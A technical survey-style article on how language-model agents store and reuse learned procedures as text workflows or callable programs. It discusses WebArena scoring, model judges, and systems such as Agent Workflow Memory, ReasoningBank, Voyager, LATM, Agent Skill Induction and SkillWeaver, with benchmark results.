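# Programmatic skills and reusable workflows for language-model agents

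## What a learned procedure is

Programmatic skills and reusable workflows are procedures that a language-model agent stores after doing a task and reuses on later tasks. A language-model agent is software in which a large language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, chooses actions in an environment such as a web browser or a code repository. An agent without stored procedures works out every task from scratch. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of error a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new.

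A learned procedure can be stored as text that the model reads or as a program that it calls. Researchers disagree about which makes agents more reliable, and the choice also affects how much of an agent's behavior an outsider can check in advance.

### The agent loop

A user gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language. The agent receives an observation of its environment, the model picks an action, the environment carries the action out and so moves to a new state, and the agent observes again. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, describe one turn of this loop with two mappings, which in slightly simplified notation are:

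- π(o₀ … oₜ, a₀ … aₜ₋₁; M, A) → aₜ
- T(sₜ, aₜ) → sₜ₊₁

sₜ is the state at step t, oₜ is what the agent observes of it, and aₜ is the action. M is the agent's memory, and A is its action space, the set of actions it may call at that step. The first line is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action. The second line is the environment's response. State and observation differ because a website's state includes a whole database, while the agent sees one page, often as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields). The loop ends when the agent issues a closing action, such as sending the user an answer, or runs out of permitted steps.

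The model chooses based on its weights and the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The instruction, the observations so far, the memory and the list of available actions all share that limited space. Anything an agent has stored from earlier tasks can influence the model's choice only if at least a name and a description of it are in the window.

An agent starts with primitive actions, the basic operations that the environment offers. Wang and colleagues gave their web agents fifteen, including clicking an element, filling a field, choosing from a menu, opening a tab, sending a message to the user and reporting that a task is impossible. They illustrate their method with a small task in which an agent uses an online shop's administration site to count the customer reviews that contain the word "satisfied". The agent solved it in five actions.

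```
click('Marketing')
click('All Reviews')
fill(757, 'satisfied')
click('Search')
send_msg_to_user('2')
```

The trajectory of this attempt is the list of actions together with the pages the agent saw between them. Some of it is about the shop, and some is only about this question. The Marketing menu and its All Reviews entry are useful to anyone who wants to look at reviews. The word "satisfied" came from the user. The number 757 is a label for the search box on that page, and such labels are unreliable elsewhere. In three workflows for the shopping site that Wang and colleagues print, the agent types its search into element 621, element 565 and element 473. The 2 in the last line is the answer, and it is right only until another customer writes a review containing that word. To make the trajectory reusable, a person or a program has to decide which of these details to keep and which to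 leave open, a step researchers call induction.

### The four parts of a skill

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as a reusable procedure with four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). The applicability condition C takes the current observation and the goal and returns whether the skill applies. The policy π takes the observation and the history and returns the next action or a call to another skill. The termination condition T determines whether the skill has finished, successfully or not. The interface R consists of a name, parameters and a description of what the skill returns.

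For the reviews task, a skill would apply when the agent is logged in to the administration site and the goal concerns reviews that mention some word. Its policy would be to go through the Marketing menu and use the search box. It would stop once the filtered list appears. The agent would call the skill by name, with the search word as its only parameter.

Jiang and colleagues defend the definition by removing one part at a time. Without C, a procedure cannot be matched to the situations it suits. Without T, the caller has no signal for when to resume. Without R, no other program can call the procedure, and without π, only a label remains. Few stored procedures state all four parts explicitly. In the search function that Wang and colleagues print as an example, the policy is three lines of code, the stopping point is the last line, and only a sentence of documentation indicates when to use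 it. The model decides from that sentence whether the function fits. Jiang and colleagues allow for this because their four parts describe a logical interface, and the surrounding system may supply C and T.

Other surveys divide a skill into different parts. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists six, including the tools a skill may use and its intended effects. Those two additions matter little for completing tasks but a good deal for checking a skill, since a reviewer needs to know what it may access and what should be true after it runs.

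The definition separates a skill from several things that resemble it:

- A plan for the reviews task ("find the reviews page, filter it, count") helps with one attempt, and the agent then discards it.
- A single tool call, such as one click or one web search, involves no sequence and no decision about when to stop.
- A stored fact ("two reviews contain the word") records what was the case. It gives no instructions for finding out again next month.
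- A change to the model's weights can make the agent better at the task too, but it leaves no separate object that anyone could open, edit or delete.

The line between a fact and a procedure is not always clear. "Reviews are under Marketing" is a fact, but it is also most of the procedure for finding reviews. Surveys also differ on whether trained weights can count as skills. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts adapters, small sets of extra weights trained for a purpose, as one of six senses of "skill" in current papers. Badhe and colleagues require that a skill sit outside the model, so that people can revise it without retraining. Li's comparison gives a reason to prefer the narrower usage when the question is what an outsider can check, because it lists adapters as neither editable without retraining nor open to audit as text.

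### Four forms, and who chooses the next action

| Form | What the agent keeps from the reviews task | Who decides the next action at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | The five actions and the pages between them | The model, with the old attempt as an example to imitate |
| Text workflow | "Open Marketing, then All Reviews; type the word into the search box; search; report the count" | The model, at every step |
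| Program | A function that performs the clicks, with the word as a parameter | The model decides whether to call it and with which word; the code then decides each action until it returns |
| Skill package | An instruction file, perhaps with a script that runs the search | The model for the written steps, the script for its own |

A raw trajectory is the easiest form to store and the least general. Software could also replay the recording without making any decisions, but it would then type "satisfied" whatever the user had asked about and report 2 whatever the page showed.

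Text workflows and programs enter the agent loop at different points. Agent Workflow Memory, which writes workflows as text, adds each new workflow d to the memory, so M becomes M ∪ {d}. Agent Skill Induction, by Wang and colleagues, adds each new program d to the action space, so A becomes A ∪ {d}. The model receives both the memory and the action list as text in its context window, but workflows and programs are executed differently. A model following a text workflow sees every new page and may depart from the written steps, for better or worse, whereas a model that calls a program sees the page again only after all the program's clicks have run.

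Skill packages can combine written instructions with executable code. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, sort them by what accompanies the instruction file: further text, executable code, or both. They expect packages with both to take the most upkeep, because the documents and code must be kept consistent. Packages can also save space in the context window, because the agent first reads only a short description of each one and loads the full instructions when a task requires them. Badhe and colleagues call this progressive disclosure.

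### Older versions of the idea

In 1972 Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson extended STRIPS, the planning program for the robot Shakey, so that it kept plans that had worked. The program replaced the particular rooms and boxes in a plan with variables and saved the result as a macro-operator, which the planner could then use as a single step in a longer plan. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has a closely related idea called the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out in 1999. An option consists of the states in which it may start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. Jiang and colleagues map these onto the first three parts of their own definition. They add a callable interface because an agent or another program has to be able to call a skill by name, whereas a higher-level policy picks options implicitly.

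Library learning is the closest precedent for how agents now learn programs. It comes from program synthesis, where a computer writes programs to meet a specification. DreamCoder, a system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, solves a batch of small problems by writing programs, searches the solutions for recurring fragments, and adds a fragment to its library as a new function when reusing it saves more space than storing it takes. DreamCoder could test a program against examples with known answers, and STRIPS had explicit logical statements of what each action required and changed. By contrast, an agent on a website has pages of text and, very often, no certain signal that it has succeeded.

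### WebArena

Much of the research on skills for web agents measures success on WebArena, a benchmark that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built at Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of working websites that researchers run on their own machines: a shop, the shop's administration site, a discussion forum, a GitLab server for software projects, and supporting tools including a map. A wrong purchase on these sites harms nobody, and scripts reset them to the same starting state so that two agents can face identical conditions.

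The benchmark has 812 tasks, which its makers produced by filling in blanks in 241 templates, about 3.3 tasks per template. An agent that learns a procedure from one task will often meet another task from the same template later in the run, so a good score can come from reusing procedures on very similar tasks. Tasks from the same template can differ in difficulty, however. Zhou and colleagues' GPT-4 agent solved every version of only four of the 61 templates they examined. One template asked the agent to fork (copy) a single named repository in one version and all of Facebook's repositories in another, which takes far more steps.

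Programs do nearly all of the scoring. When the agent must find information, the scorer compares its answer with a reference answer. The scorer either requires an exact match, checks that the answer contains certain strings, or, where wording can vary, uses a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. When the agent must change something or reach a certain page, a program inspects the site itself, for instance by fetching the newest forum post and checking it for the required words. Some tasks are impossible by design, and the correct response is to say so. In 2023, five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, and the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the full set, a result that is now only a historical baseline. On *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark of 300 tasks on twenty applications, the best agent tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored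 37.0%.

The scoring programs make a fair number of mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct work. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports a review of 229 WebArena tasks that found faulty annotations in 75 and faulty scoring in another 59, and estimates that these faults alone would make scores stall at around 80%. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), reviewers checked 23 attempts that WebArena had marked as failures and judged five to be correct. That sample is small, but the result is consistent with the larger review.

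Research groups have responded by repairing the benchmark. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, corrected 71 tasks (one reference answer gave 24 orders where the right count was 21) and replaced the string comparisons with a majority vote of five language models. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, removed the language model from scoring. Agents there return structured answers, which software converts to a standard format before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. The new scorer also catches some false successes that the old one could pass, such as an agent reaching the right page but never reporting the data the user had asked for.

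Two WebArena percentages from different papers may therefore be based on different answer keys and scorers. Comparisons within one paper are safer, though strict string matching can still favour an agent that gives shorter answers.

### The model judge

An agent that learns from its own attempts needs to tell which trajectories are worth turning into skills, but unlike a benchmark's scorer, it usually doesn't have the right answer to check them against. The common solution is a model judge, a language model that reads the record of an attempt and decides whether it succeeded.

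Wang and colleagues' judge receives the user's request, the agent's actions, the final page and the agent's reply. It writes out its reasoning, then returns "success" or "failure". Its instructions are to be strict and to check whether the actions could have produced the answer. If the user wanted the most-searched items in a shop and the agent never sorted the list, the attempt has probably failed, however plausible the reply looks. For the reviews task, the judge has no reference answer and must decide whether "2" is right from the clicks and the final page. Only attempts that pass go on to induction. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's own scorer to compute the success rates they report, not to select attempts.

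A judge's precision is the share of the attempts it marks successful that did succeed, and its recall is the share of successful attempts that it marks successful. Low precision is more dangerous for an agent building a skill library, because it adds procedures from failed attempts to the library as if they worked. Low recall mostly leaves out procedures that worked. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared judges with human experts on several web benchmarks and found none with precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts each judge marked successful had failed.

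*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports a better result on the same expert verdicts for a judge built on OpenAI's o4-mini. On the WebArena part, that judge had a precision of 81.2% and a recall of 58.0%. WebArena's own scoring rules had 79.0% and 53.8%, so they missed nearly half of the attempts that the experts counted as successes. A good judge can therefore be about as trustworthy as the official scorer, although nearly one in five of its approvals is wrong. These figures are for models from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

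Wang and colleagues used a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the agent, the judge and the writer of the skills. Even with a better model, if the agent misreads a page or misunderstands what the user wanted, the judge may well make the same mistake and approve the result.

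## Workflows written as text for the model to read

Once a judge approves an attempt, one way to reuse it on the next task is to write out the procedure and put it in the model's prompt. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that later papers commonly compare themselves with. Three of the four researchers later wrote the paper on Agent Skill Induction, which stores programs instead.

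### From attempts to workflows

The method starts from experiences, each a pair e = (q, P) of the user's instruction q and the trajectory P = (p₁ … pₙ), where each step p = (o, a) pairs an observation with the action the agent took. A workflow has nearly the same structure, with a description d of what it achieves followed by a series of steps. Each step contains a description of the page in words, the reasoning that leads to the action, and the action itself. The action looks like a line of code, but the model only reads it, and plain-English actions did about as well when tested.

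An induction module I maps a set of experiences E to a set of workflows W:

- I(E) → W

In the main version, I is a language model prompted to extract sub-routines that recur across tasks, each with at least two steps and little overlap with the others. It is also prompted to replace values that change from task to task with descriptive names, or slots. An instruction to buy dry cat food on Amazon should yield a workflow for finding a product on Amazon, with `{product-name}` in place of "dry cat food".

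In this format, a workflow for the reviews task from the previous section could look like this:

```
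## shopping admin: Count reviews that contain a word
The dashboard shows the main menu. Reviews are under
Marketing, so I will open that menu.
click('marketing_menu_id')
The menu lists All Reviews. I will open it.
click('all_reviews_id')
The page shows every review and a search box. I will
enter the word.
fill('search_box_id', '{word}')
The box contains the word. I will run the search.
click('search_button_id')
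The list now shows only matching reviews. I will count
them and report the number.
send_msg_to_user('{count}')
```

The word "satisfied", the answer 2 and the element number 757 are now slots. Real workflows can still contain specific values like these. In the examples published by Wang, Mao and colleagues, the workflow for the shop's administration site uses names such as `field_id`, but the one for GitLab still lists the search box as element 130 and the contributors link as element 311. The model can ignore these old numbers and pick the right element from the current page.

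### Offline and online learning

With the workflows added to its memory M, the model L chooses each action as follows:

- L(q, M + W, o) → a

The source of the experiences depends on the setting. In the offline setting, the agent has a collection of correct examples that people annotated or a model synthesized. The induction model reads all the examples for a website in one prompt and writes a set of workflows, and the agent uses that set for every test task.

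In the online setting there are no examples. The agent begins with a memory that contains only documentation of its primitive actions, and it works through the test tasks one at a time. After task t, a model judge L_eval labels the experience eₜ with 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the label is 1, the agent induces workflows from that experience and adds them before the next task:

- if L_eval(eₜ) = 1, then I(eₜ) → {wₜ} and Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + {wₜ}

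If the label is 0, the memory does not change. Wang, Mao and colleagues ran the loop separately for each website, which kept the memory small, at 7.4 workflows on average for WebArena.

Offline examples are more reliable, but they may cover the wrong tasks. On one benchmark, the training examples for Amazon were about buying things, while one test task was to apply for a job there. A memory that combined offline and online workflows scored between the offline-only and online-only memories on tasks from familiar websites. The researchers suspect that the offline workflows interfered with the online ones.

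Online learning also lets workflows build on each other. On WebArena's map site, the agent induced a workflow called "find a place by its name" from its first few tasks. When a later task required a place's zip code, the agent followed that workflow to find the place, took further steps to get the code, and induced a longer workflow, "get the zip code of a place", from the whole attempt. Workflows in the text format can't call one another, so the longer workflow repeats the earlier steps. If the map site changed its search page, both workflows would need correcting.

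### The original results

Agent Workflow Memory solved 35.5% of WebArena tasks with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. BrowserGym, then the best published agent that used no human knowledge of the particular sites, had solved 23.5%. SteP, an agent with fourteen workflows that experts had written for WebArena, had solved 33.0%. These scores are now of historical interest, but the 12-point gain over BrowserGym made the method influential.

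The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The BrowserGym agent that scored 23.5% read each page's HTML as well as its accessibility tree, whereas Agent Workflow Memory read only the tree. When Wang, Mao and colleagues ran BrowserGym on the tree alone, it scored 15.0%, which would make the gain more than 20 points. However, that score is hard to reconcile with the same agent's results on the five individual sites, which were between 17.2% and 25.5% on four sites and 14.8% on the fifth. The 12-point gain over the 23.5% baseline is the more cautious figure.

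Tasks built from the same template can be near-copies of each other, which could explain the gain. A test on one randomly chosen task per template, 197 in total, checked for this. The agent with workflows solved 33.2% of these tasks, compared with 32.1% for SteP, which uses hand-written workflows, and 20.5% for BrowserGym, which uses the accessibility tree and no workflows. That is about two more tasks than SteP and 25 more than BrowserGym, so near-copies do not explain most of the improvement over the agent without workflows.

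The second benchmark, Mind2Web, consists of recorded tasks on real websites. At each step the agent predicts the next action, and the step succeeds if both the page element and the operation match the recording. With workflows from the offline setting, GPT-4 got 45.1% of steps right on the main test, against 36.2% for MindAct, an earlier agent without workflows. All of the gain came from choosing the right element. The operation score was slightly lower than MindAct's (57.3 against 60.6), and the paper suggests that the workflows sometimes led the agent to actions that did not suit the current page. GPT-4 with workflows completed only 4.8% of whole tasks and MindAct 2.0%, because a single wrong step fails the task.

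### How much the rewriting matters

Wang, Mao and colleagues also tried extracting workflows without a language model. Their rule-based version groups trajectories that have the same sequence of action types, such as click, click, type, and keeps one at random from each group. Then it deletes any click or typing step whose argument is not a valid element number. The output is essentially a small set of cleaned-up past attempts, because the method doesn't split trajectories into sub-routines or replace particular values with slots.

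On WebArena, the rule-based version solved 35.6% of tasks and the model-based version 35.5%. The model's rewriting visibly helped only by reducing the number of steps per task from 6.3 to 5.9. Abstraction, which the paper's name and examples emphasize, added almost nothing to the success rate, so almost all of the gain on this benchmark seems to come from showing the model a few varied attempts on the same site.

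This result may not generalize far, for two reasons. The rule-based version removed duplicates using WebArena's template labels, which an agent outside a benchmark would not have. WebArena's sites also stay the same throughout, so a complete old attempt has a good chance of fitting a new task. On Mind2Web, where training and test tasks differ more, the model-based version got 45.1% of steps right, against 43.4% for the rule-based version. Even there, the cleaned-up attempts account for 7.2 of the 8.9 points gained over MindAct.

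*Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) later found similar results when it compared ways of storing correct training examples for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an egg. GPT-4o completed 42.1% of the test tasks with no memory, 56.4% with abstract scripts that a model had distilled from the examples, 74.3% with the full trajectories, and 77.9% with both. The order was the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B. *Memp* states that scripts generalize better to new tasks, but in its own results the full trajectories beat the scripts on the test set for all three models.

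Memory did not help on every benchmark. On TravelPlanner, which tests trip planning, the share of GPT-4o's plans that met the user's hard constraints fell from 12.9% without memory to 9.8% with both kinds of memory. This may be because an old itinerary is a poor guide for a new traveller with a different budget.

### Strategies and lessons from failure

Agent Workflow Memory discards failed attempts, which are the majority on a hard benchmark. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) learns from failures too. After each task, a model judge labels the attempt a success or a failure, and the agent's own model then writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short body. The model is prompted to explain why a successful attempt worked, or what went wrong in a failed one and how to prevent it. It is also told to write the items as general strategies,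 without mentioning particular websites or queries.

In one example from ReasoningBank, agents were asked for the date of a customer's first purchase. The agent without memory looked at the "Recent Orders" table and reported the latest date. The agent with ReasoningBank had a memory item about going through the complete order history, and it found the correct date. This item would help with many questions about orders, including ones that require different clicks, whereas a workflow describes one route through the site.

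Ouyang and colleagues measured how much failures contribute to an agent's memory by running Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. The model solved 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with strategies drawn only from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from failures added. Most of the improvement therefore came from successes, and the failures added about six solved tasks. Feeding failed attempts to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. This is unsurprising because a workflow is a list of steps to follow, with no place for a warning.

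On the same site, the judge's verdicts matched the official scorer's on only 72.7% of attempts, yet simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates. Mistaken advice may do limited damage if the model can ignore it, and the prompt includes an instruction to discuss at each step whether an item applies. The agent did best there with items from only the single most similar past task, and its success rate dropped steadily to 44.4% as the number of past tasks in the prompt rose to four.

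Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, sort the lessons by what happened in the attempt:

- A clean success yields a strategy tip, such as checking the cart, address and payment method before starting a checkout.
- An error that the agent overcame yields a recovery tip: if checkout fails for lack of a payment method, add one and only then retry.
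- A success that took needless steps yields an optimization tip, such as emptying a cart with one command instead of removing items one by one.

The IBM Research system also tries to find the decision that caused each outcome, which may be many steps before the error appeared. Every tip includes when to apply it and a link to the trajectory it came from, so people can check the evidence. The system can also split a trajectory into phases, such as logging in or retrieving a list, because a tip about logging in to Spotify may also help with a payment app.

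They tested the system with GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps through their APIs. On tasks the agent had not learned from, tips raised the share it completed from 69.6% to 73.2%. AppWorld groups variants of the same task, usually three, into scenarios, and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every variant rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. Tips therefore seem to have improved the agent's consistency more than its capability. The choice of tips mattered a lot, and one setting, which took tips from only the three most similar past tasks, left the agent slightly worse than with no tips (66.7% of tasks and 48.2% of scenarios).

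### Revising old entries

A memory that only grows will come to hold duplicates and contradictions. ReasoningBank appends every new item and removes none, a simplification meant to isolate the effect of the items' content. Memp (Fang, Liang and colleagues) compared three ways of updating a memory: add every attempt, add only successes, or repair entries that fail. To repair an entry that has led the agent to a failure, a model reads it together with the failed trajectory and rewrites it in place. By the end of the run, repair led the next-best method by 0.7 points. Memp used the benchmark's reward to detect failed attempts. An agent with only a model judge would sometimes rewrite entries that were fine.

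The IBM system merges tips instead. It clusters tips for the same kind of subtask, and a model then combines duplicates and resolves conflicts, favoring tips from successful attempts. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and periodically replaces a whole group of entries with a new, shorter set, using a model trained for this job.

Their examples show that such cleaning can help but can also delete information the agent needs. In a simulated science task about animal lifespans, one entry in the old memory named the crocodile as the longest-lived animal and another named the sea turtle. A third contained a garbled command, which the agent repeated until it ran out of steps. The rewritten memory contained only advice to compare the available animals, and the agent succeeded in three steps. In a household task, though, the rewriting removed a note of which desks held the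 alarm clock and the lamp, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk.

### The same methods with newer models

Ouyang et al. and Ye et al. each reran Agent Workflow Memory on WebArena alongside other methods. The table gives success rates in percent. "Raw trajectories" refers to Synapse, which shows the model similar past attempts unedited.

| Model | Source | No memory | Raw trajectories | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
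|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ouyang and colleagues | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ouyang and colleagues | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ouyang and colleagues | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ye and colleagues | 44.6 | not tested | 52.0 | 49.8 |

In the first three rows, the gain ranges from slightly below zero to 3.6 points, down from 12 points in 2024. Workflows and raw trajectories score similarly, as the rule-based experiment suggested they would. The gain may have shrunk because stronger models need less help navigating an online shop. But Ouyang and colleagues also changed the method. They gave every memory system the same retrieval step, which by default supplies material from one similar past task, while the original put all of a site's workflows in the prompt.

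In the last row, by contrast, workflows add 7.4 points and score higher than ReasoningBank. Memp scored 50.8% in the same comparison and Auto-Dreamer 52.3%, just 0.3 points above Agent Workflow Memory. These tests covered only three of the WebArena sites and averaged over them, so the rows are not comparable with each other. Each paper's own method scored highest, and neither result shows which kind of text is best. Memory size is easier to compare. At the end of the run, ReasoningBank's memory had grown to about 24,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while the workflows took up 890.

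## Skills written as programs the agent can call

Systems that store skills as programs usually test each function before keeping it, because a bad line in a function runs on every call, whereas a model can ignore a bad line in a text workflow.

### Voyager and LATM

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and crafting tools, by writing JavaScript functions. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current inventory and surroundings, then writes a function for it, which the agent runs in the game. The game's messages and any error from the code go into the prompt for the next draft. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and the error message led it to craft a wooden axe instead. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, decides from the agent's state whether the task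 is complete and, if not, suggests changes. The agent stores the function once the critic confirms success, or moves on to another task after four unsuccessful rounds.

Voyager turns the description of each stored function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do it, and Voyager retrieves the five functions whose descriptions best match that suggestion and the latest feedback from the game. GPT-4 can call these functions in the new function it writes, so later skills build on earlier ones.

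Voyager stored a function only after one run that a model, called the critic, judged successful in whatever situation the agent was in. When Wang, Xie and colleagues removed the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items. But the critic also gave repair advice and decided when to move on, so this figure doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping bad functions out of the library. The critic also made mistakes, such as not recognizing that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider. Still, the stored functions helped in a new world. Starting with an empty inventory, the agent took an average of 18 rounds of prompting to make a golden sword with its library and 30 without it, over three attempts each.

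*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATM in the same month, with a stricter test. GPT-4 writes a Python function for a type of problem, and the much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo uses it on all later problems of that type. For scheduling, the function takes two people's free times and the length of a meeting and returns the earliest slot that suits both. GPT-4 writes the function from three solved examples, then turns three others into unit tests, short programs that call the function and compare the result with the known answer. If a test fails, GPT-4 may correct how the test calls the function, but not the function itself. A function that passes goes into GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt, together with examples of how to turn a question into a call.

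With a function to call, GPT-3.5's accuracy on scheduling rose from 18.9% to 100%. On puzzles about the order of five objects, it rose only from 66.4% to 79.7%, while GPT-4 reached 86.6% with the same function. Many of GPT-3.5's remaining errors probably came from translating the puzzle into arguments for the function.

Testing on new examples exposed functions that didn't generalize. For three of the six problem types, GPT-3.5 failed in all five tries to write a function that passed. Cai and colleagues found that its functions for the hard types often worked only on the examples used to write them. The tests were much less useful for repairing functions, because error messages led to a successful correction in only 2 of 60 trials.

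### Turning an attempt into functions

An agent on a website usually has no solved examples to test new functions against, so Agent Skill Induction, by Wang and colleagues, tests them by rerunning the original task. It uses only attempts that the model judge has approved.

The agent first cleans the record of the attempt. It removes steps that caused execution errors, such as actions with badly formed arguments, so that they don't end up in a function. A language model also condenses the reasoning recorded with each action into one sentence, which cuts its average length from 87.9 to 13.4 tokens per step. In the reviews task from the first section, where the agent counts reviews containing the word "satisfied", no steps failed, so all five actions remain.

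The model then writes functions from the cleaned record. For the reviews task it writes two, which in outline are:

```
def open_marketing_reviews():
    click('Marketing')
    click('All Reviews')

def search_reviews(search_box_id, search_button_id,
                   search_term):
    fill(search_box_id, search_term)
    click(search_button_id)
```

The menu names stay fixed, while the search word and the element numbers become arguments. The agent reads the current numbers from the page before it calls a function. Two functions work better than one here because the search box appears only after the reviews page opens, and an agent calling one combined function would have to supply the box's number before seeing the box.

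The prompt for this step specifies functions of two to five actions that are general enough for similar tasks, with documentation that covers their arguments and return values and includes an example call. It forbids try-except blocks, which let a program continue after an error and could prevent the later test from detecting a failed click. It also requires that the function compute any message to the user rather than take it as an argument. Otherwise, the model could write a "skill" that only repeats an answer it already has.

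### The admission test

The simplest test would be to give the agent the same task again with the new functions available. Wang and colleagues found that the agent then often solves the task without using them. To force their use, the model rewrites the old trajectory so that it calls the functions wherever they fit:

```
open_marketing_reviews()
search_reviews(757, 'Search', 'satisfied')
send_msg_to_user('2')
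```

The last line contains the answer from the first attempt. If the agent ran all three lines, the user would receive "2" even if both functions did nothing, and a judge checking the answer could approve the functions. The method therefore deletes every primitive action after the last call to a new function, which leaves only the first two lines in the reviews task.

These two lines are the prefix, which the agent must run first. They should bring it to the filtered list of reviews. From there, it should finish the task in the usual way, by counting the reviews on the page and sending the answer itself. Its step limit is reduced by the length of the prefix. If `open_marketing_reviews()` had opened the wrong page, the agent would have to notice and recover, or it would probably give a wrong answer.

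The new functions enter the library only if the complete rerun, the prefix plus the agent's own steps, meets three conditions:

- The model judge decides that the rerun solved the task.
- The rerun contains at least one call to at least one of the new functions.
- Every call to a skill changes the environment.

The third condition catches functions that run without an error but have no effect, for example because they click on something that isn't a link. The agent adds only the functions that the rerun called. If the model had also written a function for sorting reviews and the rerun didn't call it, the agent would discard it.

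The test doesn't remove the judge's mistakes, since the same judge approved the original attempt. A faulty function can also pass if the agent repairs its work by hand. The test still filters heavily. On the shopping site, the judge approved 58 attempts for induction, and new functions passed the test on 15.6% of turns. If a turn means one of the site's 187 tasks, that is about 29 tasks, half the number the judge approved. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores text workflows without running them first, added workflows on 31.4% of turns.

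### A larger memory or a larger action space

Suppose the next user asks how many reviews contain the word "disappointed". An agent with a text workflow has a larger memory but the same actions as before, so it reads the workflow and makes five separate decisions: open the menu, open the list, type the word, search, and report. The two functions expand the agent's action space and reduce this to three decisions. The agent calls `open_marketing_reviews()`, reads the new page to find the search box and calls `search_reviews(...)` with "disappointed", then reports the count.

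A skill's format has to match how the agent will use it. When Wang and colleagues put programs in the agent's memory without adding them to its action space, the agent often tried to call them and got an error.

Unlike a text workflow, a function can also call earlier functions. For example, a later skill for finding the newest review could start by calling `open_marketing_reviews()`. If the shop renamed its Marketing menu, someone would need to correct only that function. In the original WebArena experiments, the agent with programs also solved more tasks than the one with text workflows, though later comparisons complicate that result.

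### SkillWeaver: practice before the first task

Agent Skill Induction learns only from tasks that users bring, so the first user of a site does not benefit. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) has the agent practise on a website beforehand. The model looks at a page and lists functions a visitor might find useful. It rates each one for usefulness, estimates how many clicks and typing actions it would replace, and picks the one with the highest total.

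The agent then attempts the proposed task, and a model judge reads the log and the final screenshot to decide whether it succeeded. If the attempt succeeded, the model writes a Python function from it. An automatic check looks for common coding mistakes, and the model rewrites the function if there are any. The agent repeats this process for 160 rounds on each site, and in each round it either attempts a new skill or tests an old one. It can use its existing functions as it practises, and it eventually starts to write functions that combine them. One such function closes a pop-up and then calls two others to filter a list of search results.

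These functions work differently from those in Agent Skill Induction. The prompts forbid element numbers as arguments and require each function to start by opening a fixed page on the site. The code finds elements by their type and label, such as a button named "Search". For the reviews task, such a function would need only the search word, and the agent could call it from any page. However, opening a fixed page could discard unfinished work, such as a half-completed form, so these functions are less suitable for the middle of a task.

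Zheng and colleagues also test functions on new inputs. If a function needs no arguments, the system runs it as is. Otherwise, the model makes up suitable values. On Drugs.com, for example, the agent learned a function that identifies a pill from its imprint, color and shape. One run failed because several elements on the page matched the description of the "Search" button, so the model replaced the description with a more specific one. The function's documentation includes a log of such runs, which later callers can read. These made-up inputs can expose code that works only for one pill, but unlike LATM's test examples, they have no known answers.

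With GPT-4o, the practised functions raised the success rate on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini rose from 9.2% to 14.1% using functions that GPT-4o had learned, so a strong model can prepare skills for a weaker one on websites, not only on LATM's puzzles. The functions did about as well as the sites' official programming interfaces on the forum and the shop, but worse on GitLab and the map.

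A working function is useful only if the agent calls it correctly. On a recipe site, GPT-4o had a function for finding recipes by cuisine but didn't use it when the user asked it to save a hamburger recipe. For another request, it chose a suitable function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned no results.

An agent that practises on a live website takes real actions that no user has requested. On live sites, SkillWeaver prompts the agent to avoid actions such as creating accounts or contacting people. When Zheng and colleagues evaluated the agent on real websites, they checked every action by hand before it ran.

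### SkillAny: skills for the middle of a task

Many useful procedures start partway through a task, when the agent has reached a particular form or menu. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) collects these by cutting each approved trajectory into overlapping windows of two to five actions. A trajectory with H actions has H − l + 1 windows of length l. The reviews task has five actions, so it gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 windows.

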